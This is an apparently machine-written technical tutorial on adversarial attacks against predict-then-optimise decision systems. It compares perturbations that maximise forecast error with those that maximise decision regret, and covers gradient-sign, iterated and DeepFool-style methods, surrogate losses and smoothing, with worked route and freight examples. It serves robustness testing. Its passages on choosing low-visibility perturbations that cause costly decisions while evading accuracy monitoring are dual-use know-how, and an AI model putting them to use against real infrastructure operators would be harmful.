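# Prediction-focused and decision-focused adversarial attacks on predict-then-optimise systems

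## Predict-then-optimise systems and the two ways of training them

A predict-then-optimise system makes decisions in two steps. A statistical model first forecasts unknown quantities, such as travel times, prices or demand. An optimisation solver then finds the action that would be best if the forecast were correct. For example, a delivery firm can use one program to predict the travel time on every road from the traffic, weather and time of day, and another to find the quickest route given those predictions. Factories that shift production to hours when electricity is cheap, a practice called demand response, similarly use price forecasts to plan their schedules.

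An attacker who tampers with such a system's input data may want to make the forecast as wrong as possible or the chosen action as bad as possible. These aims can differ, because a badly wrong forecast can still lead to the right action, and a small error in the wrong place can lead to a bad one. How much they differ depends on how the system turns the forecast into an action and on what its builders trained the model to do.

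### From input to cost

The system starts from a list of features $z$, the readings available when the decision is due. A trained model $m$ turns them into a forecast $\hat{c} = m(z)$, with one predicted cost for each thing the system could use or buy. The solver then computes

$$x^\star(\hat{c}) = \arg\min_{x \in F} \hat{c}^\top x,$$

where $x$ lists how much of each option the action uses and $F$ is the set of permitted actions. Later the true costs $c$ become known, and the operator pays $c^\top x^\star(m(z))$.

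The objective here is linear, meaning that it is the sum of each amount times its unit cost. Shortest paths, matching problems and many scheduling problems fit this form. Only the costs are uncertain, and the permitted set $F$ does not depend on the forecast. In the survey *Decision-Focused Learning*, Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023) found that almost all work in the field makes this second assumption. Under it, a corrupted forecast can lead to a costly action but never to a forbidden one.

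Take a system that chooses between two routes. Route A truly costs 10 (minutes, say) and route B truly costs 12. The system receives two readings, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and its model predicts

$$A = 100 z_1 - 10 z_2, \qquad B = 100 z_1 + 10 z_2.$$

The first reading raises both predictions equally, as a city-wide congestion index might, and the second moves them in opposite directions. At $z = (0.112,\ 0.1)$ the model predicts 10.2 for A and 12.2 for B. Both predictions are 0.2 too high, but the solver still correctly picks A.

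### Regret

The standard measure of a bad decision is regret, the true cost of the chosen action minus the true cost of the best one:

$$\text{regret}(\hat{c}, c) = c^\top x^\star(\hat{c}) - c^\top x^\star(c).$$

In the route example, regret is either 0, when the system picks A, or 2, when it picks B. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, introduced regret as a general-purpose loss for training forecasting models, called the SPO loss. If several actions tie under the forecast, their definition uses the one that turns out worst. Without this kind of rule, a model could get a perfect score by predicting zero for every cost, which makes all actions tie.

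Many forecast errors that raise the squared error leave regret unchanged. The squared error of the route forecast is $0.2^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.08$. Doubling both predictions, to 20.4 and 24.4, raises the squared error to about 262, but the solver still picks A and regret is still zero. Elmachtoub and Grigas point out that multiplying every predicted cost by the same positive number never changes the decision. A decision region is the set of forecasts that lead to the same action. The region for route A contains every pair of predictions in which A's is lower.

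Accuracy and decision quality do have some connection. A perfect forecast has zero regret, and Liu (2026), in a tutorial also titled *Decision-Focused Learning*, gives an upper bound on the regret of an imperfect one:

$$\text{regret}(\hat{c}, c) \le \|\hat{c} - c\|_* \, \|x^\star(\hat{c}) - x^\star(c)\|.$$

The norms used to measure the forecast error and the distance between the two actions must be dual to each other. With two routes, the bound is twice the larger of the two forecast errors, so a regret of 2 requires an error of at least 1 on one of the routes. Liu also shows that regret never falls as a forecast moves away from the true costs along a straight line. But the distance a forecast can move before the action changes depends on the direction, and ranges from very small to very large.

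### Two training objectives

Builders have two natural things to minimise when they fit the model to past pairs $(z_i, c_i)$. A two-stage model minimises the squared error of its forecasts,

$$\min_m \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \| m(z_i) - c_i \|^2,$$

and the builders add the solver afterwards. A decision-focused model minimises the average regret of the decisions,

$$\min_m \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ c_i^\top x^\star(m(z_i)) - c_i^\top x^\star(c_i) \right],$$

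so the solver takes part in the training itself.

The choice of training method matters only because real models make errors. Squared error penalises errors of the same size equally, whether or not they change the decision. Mandi and colleagues illustrate this with a knapsack that has room for one of two items, whose true values are 2.5 and 3, so the second is the right one to take. Forecasts of (1.5, 3) and (2.5, 2) both have a squared error of 1, but only (1.5, 3) leads to the right item. A forecast of (1.5, 4) has a larger squared error, 2, but it also leads to the right item, so its regret is zero.

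Elmachtoub and Grigas show the same effect in a fitted model. They generated 20 data points for a choice between two roads whose costs depend nonlinearly on a single feature, and fitted a straight line to each road's cost. The least-squares lines follow the data closely, but they cross far from the point where the true costs cross, and the system takes the wrong road for every feature value between the two crossings. The lines fitted to regret look nothing like the data but make no wrong choices on it. Any pair of lines that crosses at a feature value between 0.8 and 0.9 does equally well.

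Exact regret gives the same score to a model whose forecasts lie just inside the right decision region and to one whose forecasts lie deep inside it, although a small change of input might change the first model's decision and not the second's. Minimising regret also gives no reason to expect a decision-focused model's forecasts to be sensible as numbers. Elmachtoub and Grigas suggest adding some squared error to the loss where this is a problem.

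### Why regret is hard to train on

Most models learn by gradient descent: the training program computes how the loss would change with a small change in each of the model's parameters $\omega$, and adjusts them accordingly. For regret the calculation has three factors,

$$\frac{d\,\text{regret}}{d\omega} = \frac{d\,\text{regret}}{d x^\star} \cdot \frac{d x^\star}{d \hat{c}} \cdot \frac{d \hat{c}}{d \omega},$$

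and the middle one causes the difficulty. A linear programme, meaning a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, always has an optimal solution at a corner of its permitted set, and the set has finitely many corners. As the forecast varies smoothly, the solution stays at one corner and then jumps to another. Between jumps the middle factor is zero. At a jump it does not exist.

In the two-route example, if B's forecast stays at 12.2 and A's rises from 10.2 to 10.3, 11 or even 12, the solver keeps choosing A and regret stays at zero. The slope is also zero, so it doesn't indicate that a switch that would raise regret is getting closer. Once A's forecast passes 12.2, the solver switches to B, and regret jumps to 2 and stays there. Averaging over random true costs does not help, since Liu shows that expected regret also has zero gradient at almost every forecast. Elmachtoub and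 Grigas also show that ordinary two-class classification, scored by counting mistakes, is a special case of minimising regret, and minimising that count exactly can already be intractable.

Surrogate losses avoid this problem by replacing regret with a smoother function that gives usable gradients. Even with these losses, decision-focused training normally has to solve an optimisation problem for every training example on every pass through the data, which can be impractical for hard scheduling or routing problems.

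According to Liu's tutorial on the state of decision-focused training in 2026, the method can beat two-stage training when the model family is misspecified, meaning too simple to contain the true relationship, such as straight lines fitted to curved data. When the family does contain the true relationship, decision-focused training can learn more slowly from the same amount of data, because passing forecasts through the solver discards much of the information in them. The statistical theory is strongest for linear objectives with known constraints, where a good estimate of the average cost given the features is enough for an optimal decision. In other settings, the model may need to predict something other than the mean. A shop deciding how much stock to order, for instance, needs a particular quantile of demand, and ordering for the mean would generally be wrong. Liu describes the field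 as "at an early stage of development", and minimising prediction error remains attractive in practice because it is much easier to compute, so anyone testing a deployed system may encounter either kind of model.

### What the attacker can touch

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters $z$, the input of a trained model, but leaves the model, the solver and the true costs unchanged. Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, study a case where an attacker could plausibly alter the input. Their electricity price model uses forecasts of load, wind power and solar power, along with the previous day's prices. All of this data comes from outside the factory, so an intruder could corrupt it without access to the factory's scheduling software.

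In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the training data, the pairs $(z_i, c_i)$. A model trained on the altered pairs can keep producing bad forecasts even when its inputs are clean.

Adversarial label drift changes the true outcomes $c$ (the "labels" in machine learning) after the system has committed to an action, while the inputs and the model stay the same. Johnson-Yu, Finocchiaro and colleagues, in *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Predict-Then-Optimize Frameworks*, define it as the most harmful change to the outcomes within a fixed size limit, given the decision already made. The change doesn't have to come from a human attacker. In their example, a hospital predicts its demand for beds and arranges overflow space, and then a new viral variant with a different prognosis changes how many beds it needs. The worst case is used to test how well the system withstands such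 unlucky changes.

### The gradient sign method

An evasion attack is itself an optimisation problem. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ to the input that makes some loss $J$ as large as possible without exceeding a size limit:

$$\max_{\delta} J(z + \delta, c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon.$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Its effect depends on the norm $p$, so the tester needs to state both. Under the max norm ($p = \infty$), every reading may move by up to $\varepsilon$ at once. Under the Euclidean norm ($p = 2$), the limit applies to the changes combined, so a large change to one reading leaves less room for changes to the rest. Scaling also matters, because the same $\varepsilon$ applied to raw megawatts and raw euros could permit an absurdly large change in one and a negligible change in the other.

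No single budget size is right for every case. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, relate it to the precision of the sensor, reasoning that an 8-bit image discards differences smaller than 1/255 of its range, so a classifier should not react to them. Kortmann and Cramer instead consider what a human user would fail to notice. The second approach seems more useful for an operational system, though it requires knowing something about who looks at the data and how closely.

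Goodfellow and colleagues also supplied the simplest way to compute an attack, the fast gradient sign method. Near the current input, $J$ behaves roughly like a linear function whose slopes are the entries of its gradient $\nabla_z J$. If each reading may move by at most $\varepsilon$, the best use of the budget is to move every reading by the full amount in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$\tilde{z} = z + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_z J(z, c)).$$

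The change to each input depends only on the sign of its slope. With many inputs, these small changes add up. In a linear model with 1,000 inputs and an average absolute weight of 0.5, a budget of 0.01 per input can shift the output by 5. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, so good behaviour under random noise is weak evidence of good behaviour under attack.

A single step relies on the slopes staying the same all the way to the edge of the budget, and in a neural network they usually do not. The iterated version takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

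$$z^{(t+1)} = \Pi\left( z^{(t)} + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_z J(z^{(t)}, c)) \right), \qquad z^{(0)} = z.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is a projection that brings the result back inside the budget. For the max norm, this means clipping each reading to the interval from $z_i - \varepsilon$ to $z_i + \varepsilon$. The procedure is called projected gradient descent or the basic iterative method. Kortmann and Cramer use ten steps with $\alpha = 4\varepsilon/30$, so without clipping, a reading that moved the same way at every step would overshoot the budget by a third. They note that the procedure only steps towards the maximum and does not solve the problem. The damage it finds is therefore a lower bound on the damage a better attacker could do.

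How loose that limit is depends on the loss. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran the iterated method from 100,000 random starting points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without extreme outliers. This is good evidence that the method works well against image classifiers with a smooth loss, but the finding does not necessarily carry over to regret, which has plateaus and jumps.

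Both formulas leave the choice of $J$ open. Farhat (2023), in *On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning*, writes the one-step attack with a prediction loss and with regret. The gradient of regret has to pass through the solver, so the factor $dx^\star/d\hat{c}$ that stalls training also stalls the attack. At $z = (0.112,\ 0.1)$, for example, the gradient of the route system's regret with respect to each reading is exactly zero.

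## Choosing what the attack should maximise

An attacker with a fixed perturbation budget still has to decide which loss to spend it on. A prediction-focused attack maximises the error of the forecast,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \; \| m(z+\delta) - c \|_2^2,$$

and a decision-focused attack maximises the regret of the action that follows,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \; c^\top x^\star(m(z+\delta)) - c^\top x^\star(c).$$

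Both attacks target the same model with the same budget. The last term of the regret does not depend on $\delta$, so a decision-focused attacker maximises regret by maximising the cost of the chosen action.

Farhat sets one tolerance for how far a small alteration may move the forecast and another for how much it may change the quality of the decision. A system can stay within the decision tolerance while far exceeding the prediction tolerance. Farhat mentions this possibility for problems with several equally good solutions, but it is much more common, because it can happen whenever a decision region is large enough for a forecast to move around inside it.

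### The shape of decision regions

Suppose the permitted set $F$ has corners $x_1, \dots, x_K$. The solver can pick $x_j$ whenever no other corner is cheaper under the forecast, so the decision region of $x_j$ is

$$N_j = \{\hat{c} : \hat{c}^\top (x_k - x_j) \ge 0 \ \text{for every } k\}.$$

Each inequality cuts the space of forecasts along a flat boundary through the origin. The region is therefore a cone, meaning it contains the whole ray from the origin through any of its points. This is why rescaling all the predicted costs never changes the decision.

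Adding the same constant to every predicted cost is also harmless if the quantities in every permitted action add up to the same total, because the cost of every action then changes by the same amount. The two-route system meets this condition because each action uses exactly one route. A factory that must buy a fixed total amount of electricity each day also meets it. So does a path across a grid that allows only rightward and downward moves, since all such paths have the same number of steps. The condition fails on a map that allows diagonal moves, where adding a positive constant to every square's cost favours paths that cross fewer squares.

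More generally, if every permitted action satisfies some equations $Ax = b$, then adding $A^\top \lambda$ to the forecast adds the same amount, $\lambda^\top b$, to the cost of every action. A prediction-focused attacker can use the whole budget on such a change without affecting the decision.

Decision regions closely resemble the regions that a classifier assigns to its classes. *Generalization Bounds in the Predict-then-Optimize Framework* (El Balghiti, Elmachtoub and colleagues, 2019) shows that the link between regret and two-class classification extends to any number of classes. If each corner of $F$ stands for one class, and the true cost is −1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, then regret is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. A predict-then-optimise system is in effect a classifier whose classes are actions and whose mistakes cause different amounts of regret.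 Much of what researchers know about attacking classifiers therefore applies to these systems too, except that a wrong action may cause almost no regret.

### Both attacks on the two-route system

Give the attacker of the two-route system a Euclidean budget of 0.12. If the alteration is $(\delta_1, \delta_2)$, the mean squared error of the two forecasts is

$$(0.2 + 100\,\delta_1)^2 + (10\,\delta_2)^2.$$

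The first reading has far more influence on this error, so a prediction-focused attacker uses the entire budget to raise $z_1$. But the predicted gap between the routes is $B - A = 20 z_2$, which does not depend on $z_1$, so a decision-focused attacker lowers $z_2$ instead.

| Attack | Readings $(z_1, z_2)$ | Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Mean squared error | Route chosen | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
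| None | (0.112, 0.1) | 10.2 | 12.2 | 0.04 | A | 0 |
| Prediction-focused | (0.232, 0.1) | 22.2 | 24.2 | 148.84 | A | 0 |
| Decision-focused | (0.112, −0.02) | 11.4 | 11.0 | 1.48 | B | 2 |

The prediction-focused attack causes about a hundred times as much squared error as the decision-focused attack, but no regret. A tester who ran only the prediction-focused attack and measured regret would wrongly conclude that the system withstands attacks with a budget of 0.12.

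The decision-focused attack has many equally good solutions. All alterations within the budget that lower $z_2$ by more than 0.1 give a regret of 2, but their mean squared errors range from just above 1 to almost 48. An attacker who expects the operator to monitor forecast accuracy would choose one near the bottom of that range.

The norm also matters. Under a max-norm budget of 0.12, the attacker can move both readings by the full amount without having to choose between them. The largest possible mean squared error is then 150.28, and two alterations reach it. Both raise $z_1$, but one raises $z_2$ and the other lowers it. An attacker maximising squared error has no reason to prefer either, even though lowering $z_2$ costs the operator 2 and raising it costs nothing.

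### The smallest alteration that changes the decision

Instead of fixing the budget, a tester can ask how small an alteration can be and still change the decision. For a linear model, $m(z) = Wz + b$, there is an exact answer. Let $x_0$ be the action chosen on the clean input and $x_k$ a rival. The predicted cost gap between them is

$$g_k(z) = m(z)^\top (x_k - x_0),$$

and its gradient with respect to the input, $v_k = W^\top(x_k - x_0)$, is the same everywhere. An alteration $\delta$ changes the gap by $v_k^\top \delta$. Hölder's inequality limits the size of that change to $\|v_k\|_q \|\delta\|_p$, where the two norms are dual ($1/p + 1/q = 1$). To close the gap, the attacker therefore needs an alteration of size at least $g_k(z)/\|v_k\|_q$, and an alteration in the best direction achieves exactly this. The rival that is easiest to reach determines the result:

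$$r(z) = \min_{k} \frac{g_k(z)}{\| W^\top (x_k - x_0) \|_q}.$$

In the route system, the gap is 2 and its gradient is $(0, 20)$, so the smallest alteration that changes the decision has size $2/20 = 0.1$. The size is the same under the max norm because only one reading affects the gap.

At exactly 0.1 the two forecasts tie at 11.2, and the regret depends on how the tie is broken. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026), which measures regret after corrupting the features, uses the worst of the tied actions, as Elmachtoub and Grigas did. Under this rule, regret is already 2 at 0.1. If the solver breaks ties in favour of A, the attacker has to go slightly past 0.1.

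Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) derived the same formula for linear classifiers in *DeepFool* and extended it to neural networks. Their algorithm replaces the network with a linear approximation around the current input, steps to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the class changes. It then enlarges the total alteration by 2% to make sure it crosses the boundary. The procedure is greedy and can miss the smallest alteration, but it came much closer to it than a single gradient sign step did. On GoogLeNet, an image classifier, the average alteration was 0.19% of the image's norm, compared with 4.7% for the sign method. A tester relying on the sign method would therefore have overestimated the network's robustness by a factor of about 25 relative to DeepFool's result.

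When there are many actions, listing every rival is often impossible, since even simple shortest-path problems can have exponentially many paths. For a linear programme, it is enough to check the corners that share an edge with the current corner, because only they can form the boundary of that corner's decision region.

A test that stops at the first change of decision can also miss the worst outcome. Add a third route, C, that truly costs 20, and let the model predict

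$$C = 100 z_1 + 80 z_2 + 1,$$

which is 20.2 on the clean input. Lowering $z_2$ by just over 0.1 still switches the system from A to B, with a regret of 2. Lowering it by a little more than 0.114 makes C look cheapest, and regret jumps to 10. The smallest decision-changing alteration is the same as before, but the most that an attacker can gain from a budget of 0.12 is five times higher.

The same calculations appear in work on explaining decisions. Vivier-Ardisson, Forel and colleagues (2024), in *CF-OPT*, look for the smallest change of input that would have led a system to decide differently, and define three versions of the task:

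- An absolute explanation makes a named alternative the best action. For route C this takes an alteration of 0.114.
- A relative explanation only makes the named alternative at least as good as the original action. C draws level with A at 0.111, but at that point the system picks B.
- An $\varepsilon$-explanation names no alternative, and only makes the original action look worse than the best one by a chosen percentage.

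Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues point out that absolute explanations closely resemble targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants one particular output, and that $\varepsilon$-explanations resemble untargeted ones. They worked with maps from the video game Warcraft, where a neural network predicts the cost of crossing each area from a 96×96 image and a solver finds the cheapest path. When they searched without restrictions, they found changes to the image that redirected the path but were so faint that the paper magnifies them tenfold. They had to restrict the search to images that look like real maps to get useful explanations. A tester may want a similar restriction, because a small norm alone does not make an altered input plausible.

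*Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (2025) looks for the smallest change to the parameters of the optimisation problem, without a forecasting model that predicts them. For example, a patient who was refused an earlier surgery date might want to know what change would have led to one. The paper also allows changes to the constraints, which would matter for a system that forecasts capacities as well as costs.

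### What a prediction-focused test can guarantee

There is a good argument for prediction-focused testing, and it comes from splitting regret into two parts. Write $\hat{x}$ for $x^\star(\hat{c})$, the chosen action, and $x^\star$ for $x^\star(c)$, the best one. Then

$$\text{regret} = c^\top(\hat{x} - x^\star) = (c - \hat{c})^\top(\hat{x} - x^\star) + \hat{c}^\top(\hat{x} - x^\star).$$

The last term cannot be positive, because $\hat{x}$ is the cheapest action under the forecast. Dropping it gives

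$$\text{regret} \le (c - \hat{c})^\top(\hat{x} - x^\star).$$

In the decision-focused attack on the two-route system, the right-hand side is $(-1.4,\ 1.0)^\top(-1,\ 1) = 2.4$. Adding the dropped term of −0.4, which is B's apparent advantage over A, gives a regret of 2.

Applying Hölder's inequality to the right-hand side gives the norm bound in Liu's tutorial. Let $D$ be the largest distance between any two permitted actions. If a tester shows that no alteration within the budget raises the forecast error, measured in the dual norm, above $E$, then no attack with that budget can cause a regret above $DE$. The tester doesn't have to differentiate through the solver. The same $E$ gives a regret bound for every optimiser that uses the forecast, as long as its objective is linear and its $D$ is known.

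This last advantage matters when the decision problem changes after the test. In an experiment without an attacker, Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, trained models to find low-cost paths across a grid in one direction and then tested them in another. With the most strongly nonlinear data, the two-stage model had a regret of 14% of the optimal cost, while five decision-focused models had between 21% and 123%. On a knapsack problem with reduced capacity, however, four of the five decision-focused models did better than the two-stage model. Still, decision quality on one problem is not a safe guide to decision quality on another.

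The guarantee requires an upper limit on the worst-case error, though, and a gradient attack finds only a lower limit. The guaranteed bound on regret can also be very loose. For the two-route system with a Euclidean budget of 0.12, the bound is 24.4, although regret can never exceed 2.

A more precise check compares how far the forecast moves with its distance from the nearest boundary of its decision region. El Balghiti and colleagues introduced this distance as the "distance to degeneracy". *Active Learning For Contextual Linear Optimization* (Liu, Grigas and colleagues, 2023) uses it to choose which training examples to label. If the forecast's possible error is smaller than its distance to degeneracy, every plausible forecast leads to the same action, and another label is unlikely to improve the decision. The same comparison can certify that an attack will not change the decision, provided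 no alteration within the attack budget can move the forecast as far as the boundary.

In the two-route system, the clean forecast lies about 1.41 from the boundary. Changing $z_1$ by 0.01 moves the forecast by that distance, so this check certifies the decision only for budgets below 0.01. The true threshold is 0.1, ten times higher. The check is too cautious because the change that moves the forecast furthest moves it parallel to the boundary.

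The guarantee does not hold in reverse. As the prediction-focused row of the table shows, a forecast can be inaccurate even when regret under attack is low. This inaccuracy matters if staff read the forecast or another program uses it.

Making a model robust to worst-case cost may not protect its decisions either. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* tested such a method on contaminated data and found regret ranging from 38 to 85, with peaks above 100. The paper attributes this to the method treating every component of the cost as equally critical, although only some affect the decision.

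### When the two attacks coincide

For some decision problems the choice of attack makes no difference. Suppose the action can be any vector and the objective is

$$f(x, c) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|x\|^2 - c^\top x.$$

The best action under a forecast $\hat{c}$ is then $\hat{c}$ itself, so

$$\text{regret} = \tfrac{1}{2}\|\hat{c}\|^2 - c^\top \hat{c} + \tfrac{1}{2}\|c\|^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\|\hat{c} - c\|^2.$$

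Regret is half the squared error, and any alteration that maximises one also maximises the other.

A single constraint can make the two attacks differ again. Suppose a firm must divide 10 tonnes of freight between routes A and B, and each route becomes more expensive as its load grows. The total cost is $c^\top x + \frac{1}{2}\|x\|^2$, with $x_A + x_B = 10$. With true costs of 10 and 12, the best split is 6 tonnes on A and 4 on B. Raising $z_1$ by 0.12 gives forecasts of 22.2 and 24.2, which lead to the same split and no regret. Lowering $z_2$ by 0.12 gives forecasts of 11.4 and 11.0, which lead to a split of 4.8 and 5.2 and a regret of 1.44, the most this budget allows. Because the total load is fixed, error common to both forecasts doesn't change the split.

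Lee and colleagues turn this into a general formula. They consider objectives of the form $\phi(x) + c^\top x$ with linear constraints. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of $\phi$ at the chosen action, and let the rows of $J$ be the coefficients of the active constraints, those that hold with equality there. The gradient of regret with respect to the forecast is then

$$\nabla_{\hat{c}}\,\text{regret} = P_H(\hat{c} - c), \qquad P_H = H^{-1} - H^{-1}J^\top (J H^{-1} J^\top)^{-1} J H^{-1}.$$

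The matrix $P_H$ first multiplies the prediction error by $H^{-1}$, which enlarges it in directions where the objective is nearly flat and a small error can shift the action a long way. It then projects the result onto the tangent space, the set of directions in which the action can move without leaving the active constraints. This projection removes errors that only push against those constraints (the normal component).

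If $H$ is the identity and there are no constraints, $P_H$ is also the identity and the gradient of regret equals the prediction error, as in the case where the attacks coincide. In the freight problem, $P_H$ subtracts the average of the two errors from each error, so the prediction-focused attack's errors of (12.2, 12.2) become (0, 0) and the decision-focused attack's errors of (1.4, −1.0) become (1.2, −1.2).

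The formula holds only while the set of active constraints stays the same. It also requires a strictly convex objective, linearly independent active constraints, and a strictly positive multiplier on every active inequality. Linear programmes do not meet the convexity condition. At a unique optimal corner, the active constraints fix the action, so the tangent space contains only zero and the projection discards every error. In the original two-route problem, it would discard the effect of lowering $z_2$, the one change that can alter the decision. An error that this theory calls irrelevant therefore leaves the decision unchanged only if it is small enough, and an attacker's budget may well allow larger errors.

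Lee and colleagues handle linear programmes by adding a small quadratic term to the objective and returning a little of the discarded component to the gradient. Trained this way, their model had a regret of 0.44% on a 100-item knapsack problem with the most strongly nonlinear data, compared with 2.29% for the two-stage model. They did not use the projection to compute attacks.

### The true outcome or the clean forecast

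Both definitions measure damage against the true costs $c$. A tester working with historical data has these, but an attacker who must act before the outcome is settled does not. Farhat notes that the reference can instead be the model's output on the clean input. The prediction-focused attack then maximises $\|m(z+\delta) - m(z)\|^2$, and the decision-focused attack maximises

$$m(z)^\top \left[ x^\star(m(z+\delta)) - x^\star(m(z)) \right],$$

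which is the regret that would follow if the clean forecast were correct.

Kortmann and Cramer's attacker has to act before the day's electricity prices exist, so their error-maximising attack uses the clean forecast plus a little random noise as its reference. Without the noise, the distance from the reference and its gradient would both be zero at the start of the attack, and the sign method would have no direction for its first step.

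To maximise expected regret under a linear objective, an attacker needs to know only the average costs given the features. Liu shows that a forecast's expected regret exceeds that of forecasting the average costs by the forecast's regret measured against those average costs. A two-stage model trained on squared error tries to estimate this average, so its clean forecast is a reasonable substitute for the true average. A decision-focused model's output is a less reliable substitute, because its predicted costs need not be close to the actual costs. With three or more actions, an attacker who relied on these predictions could steer the system towards an action that is only slightly worse than the best.

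The substitute can also fail when the clean decision is already wrong. Suppose A truly costs 12 and B costs 10, but the model still predicts 10.2 and 12.2. The system picks A and has a regret of 2 before the attack. An attacker who relies on the clean forecast lowers $z_2$, the system switches to B, and regret falls to zero. A tester should therefore report regret both before and after the attack. The true costs are the right reference for estimating how much an operator could lose, and the clean forecast is better for measuring how easily someone could change the decision.

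## Computing a decision-focused attack and checking its strength

When the objective is linear, the exact gradient of regret is zero at almost every input, so a tester who wants to run a gradient attack has to put something in its place. Only one factor needs replacing. If $g$ stands in for the gradient of regret with respect to the forecast, the search direction in the input is

$$d = \left(\frac{\partial m}{\partial z}\right)^\top g,$$

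and ordinary backpropagation supplies the first factor. The attack then follows the iterated sign method with $d$ as the gradient, or steps along $d$ itself if the budget is Euclidean.

Work on decision-focused training offers choices of $g$, but several of them give no slope at inputs where the system decides correctly, which is where an attacker usually starts. Training instead needs a slope at inputs where the system decides wrongly, so that the model can improve.

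### Surrogate losses

The best-known surrogate is SPO+, which Elmachtoub and Grigas proposed together with the regret loss itself:

$$\ell_{\text{SPO+}}(\hat{c}, c) = \max_{x \in F} \{(c - 2\hat{c})^\top x\} + 2\hat{c}^\top x^\star(c) - c^\top x^\star(c).$$

It is convex in the forecast and never smaller than regret. Its subgradient (a slope that also exists at kinks) takes one extra call to the solver:

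$$g = 2\left(x^\star(c) - x^\star(2\hat{c} - c)\right).$$

On the clean input of the two-route system, $2\hat{c} - c$ is (10.4, 12.4). Route A has the lower cost under both these costs and the true ones, so $g$ is exactly zero. An SPO+ attack that starts from the clean input therefore never moves, and the tester records zero regret at every budget, even though lowering $z_2$ by just over 0.1 switches the system to route B.

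As a function of the readings, SPO+ for this system is $\max(0,\ 2 - 40 z_2)$. It stays flat at zero until $z_2$ falls to 0.05, where the predicted gap between the routes is half the true gap. Elmachtoub and Grigas show that in two-class classification SPO+ is the same as the hinge loss, which is also flat once an example lies far enough on the correct side of the boundary.

This flat stretch is useful in training. *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* (Mandi, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues, 2025) compares SPO+ with a self-contrastive loss whose gradient, $x^\star(c) - x^\star(\hat{c})$, is zero as soon as the decision is right. With two items worth 5 and 10, the self-contrastive gradient is already zero at predictions of 8 and 8.01, while the SPO+ gradient stays nonzero until the predictions differ by at least 2.5. A zero SPO+ gradient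 therefore guarantees some margin. In the two-route system, this margin rules out attacks smaller than 0.05, but the attacker is allowed 0.12.

If a model reaches zero SPO+ loss on its training inputs, its SPO+ gradient there is also zero, so SPO+ is a poor choice as the only attack on a model trained with it. Farhat attacked each decision-focused model in a single step from the clean input, using the same approximation the model was trained with. These attacks can have the same problem wherever training went well.

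### Smoothed optimisers

Another approach replaces the solver's abrupt choice with a gradual one. A softmax choice gives every permitted action a probability that falls as its predicted cost rises,

$$p_\tau(x) = \frac{\exp(-\hat{c}^\top x / \tau)}{\sum_{x' \in F} \exp(-\hat{c}^\top x' / \tau)},$$

and the attacker maximises the expected regret under these probabilities. The temperature $\tau$ controls how gradual the choice is. With $\tau = 1$, the two-route system picks B with probability 0.119 on the clean input. The expected regret has a slope of about −4.2 in $z_2$ and zero in $z_1$, so the attacker spends the whole budget on lowering $z_2$ and finds the attack in one step.

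At a temperature of 0.1, the slope shrinks to about −0.0000008 but still has the correct sign. At 0.01, it is so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero, and the tester sees a false plateau.

The sum in the softmax runs over every permitted action, which is impractical for most routing or scheduling problems. A tester can instead add random noise $\eta$ to the forecast several times and average the solver's answers:

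$$\bar{x}_\epsilon(\hat{c}) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} x^\star(\hat{c} + \epsilon\, \eta^{(i)}).$$

The survey by Mandi, Kotary and colleagues warns that gradients estimated this way become noisy and unstable when $\epsilon$ is small.

Quadratic regularisation smooths the optimiser without randomness:

$$x_\mu(\hat{c}) = \arg\min_{x \in F} \ \hat{c}^\top x + \mu \|x\|^2.$$

The extra term favours spreading the choice over several options. In the two-route system, B's share becomes $\frac{1}{2} - (B - A)/4\mu$, or zero if that is negative. With a predicted gap of 2, B's share is zero unless $\mu$ is greater than 1, so weak smoothing leaves the gradient at zero. With $\mu = 2$, B's share is a quarter and the slope in $z_2$ is −5.

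Mandi, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues found the same failure in larger problems. They simulated choosing the best of 5 to 100 items, with the top two predicted values always 1 apart, and the gradient of regret was zero whenever the regularisation weight was below 1. In one of their examples, the task is to minimise $yw$ with $w$ between 0 and 1, and the true $y$ is 4, so the best choice is $w = 0$. The regulariser also pulls $w$ towards 0, so the solution stays at 0 for any positive forecast. An attacker who starts from a positive forecast therefore has a zero gradient at every regularisation weight.

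Smoothing should supply only the search direction. The regret of the altered input has to come from the optimiser that the operator really uses.

### Differentiating the optimality conditions

If the objective is strictly convex, no substitute may be needed. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions are the equations and inequalities that an optimal action has to satisfy. While the set of active constraints stays the same, differentiating them gives a linear system for the change $dx$ in the action:

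$$\begin{pmatrix} H & J^\top \\ J & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} dx \\ dy \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -d\hat{c} \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

As before, $H$ contains the second derivatives of the objective and $J$ contains the coefficients of the active constraints. The change in the constraints' multipliers is $dy$. Solving the system gives $dx = -P_H\, d\hat{c}$, from which Lee and colleagues derive their gradient of regret, $g = P_H(\hat{c} - c)$.

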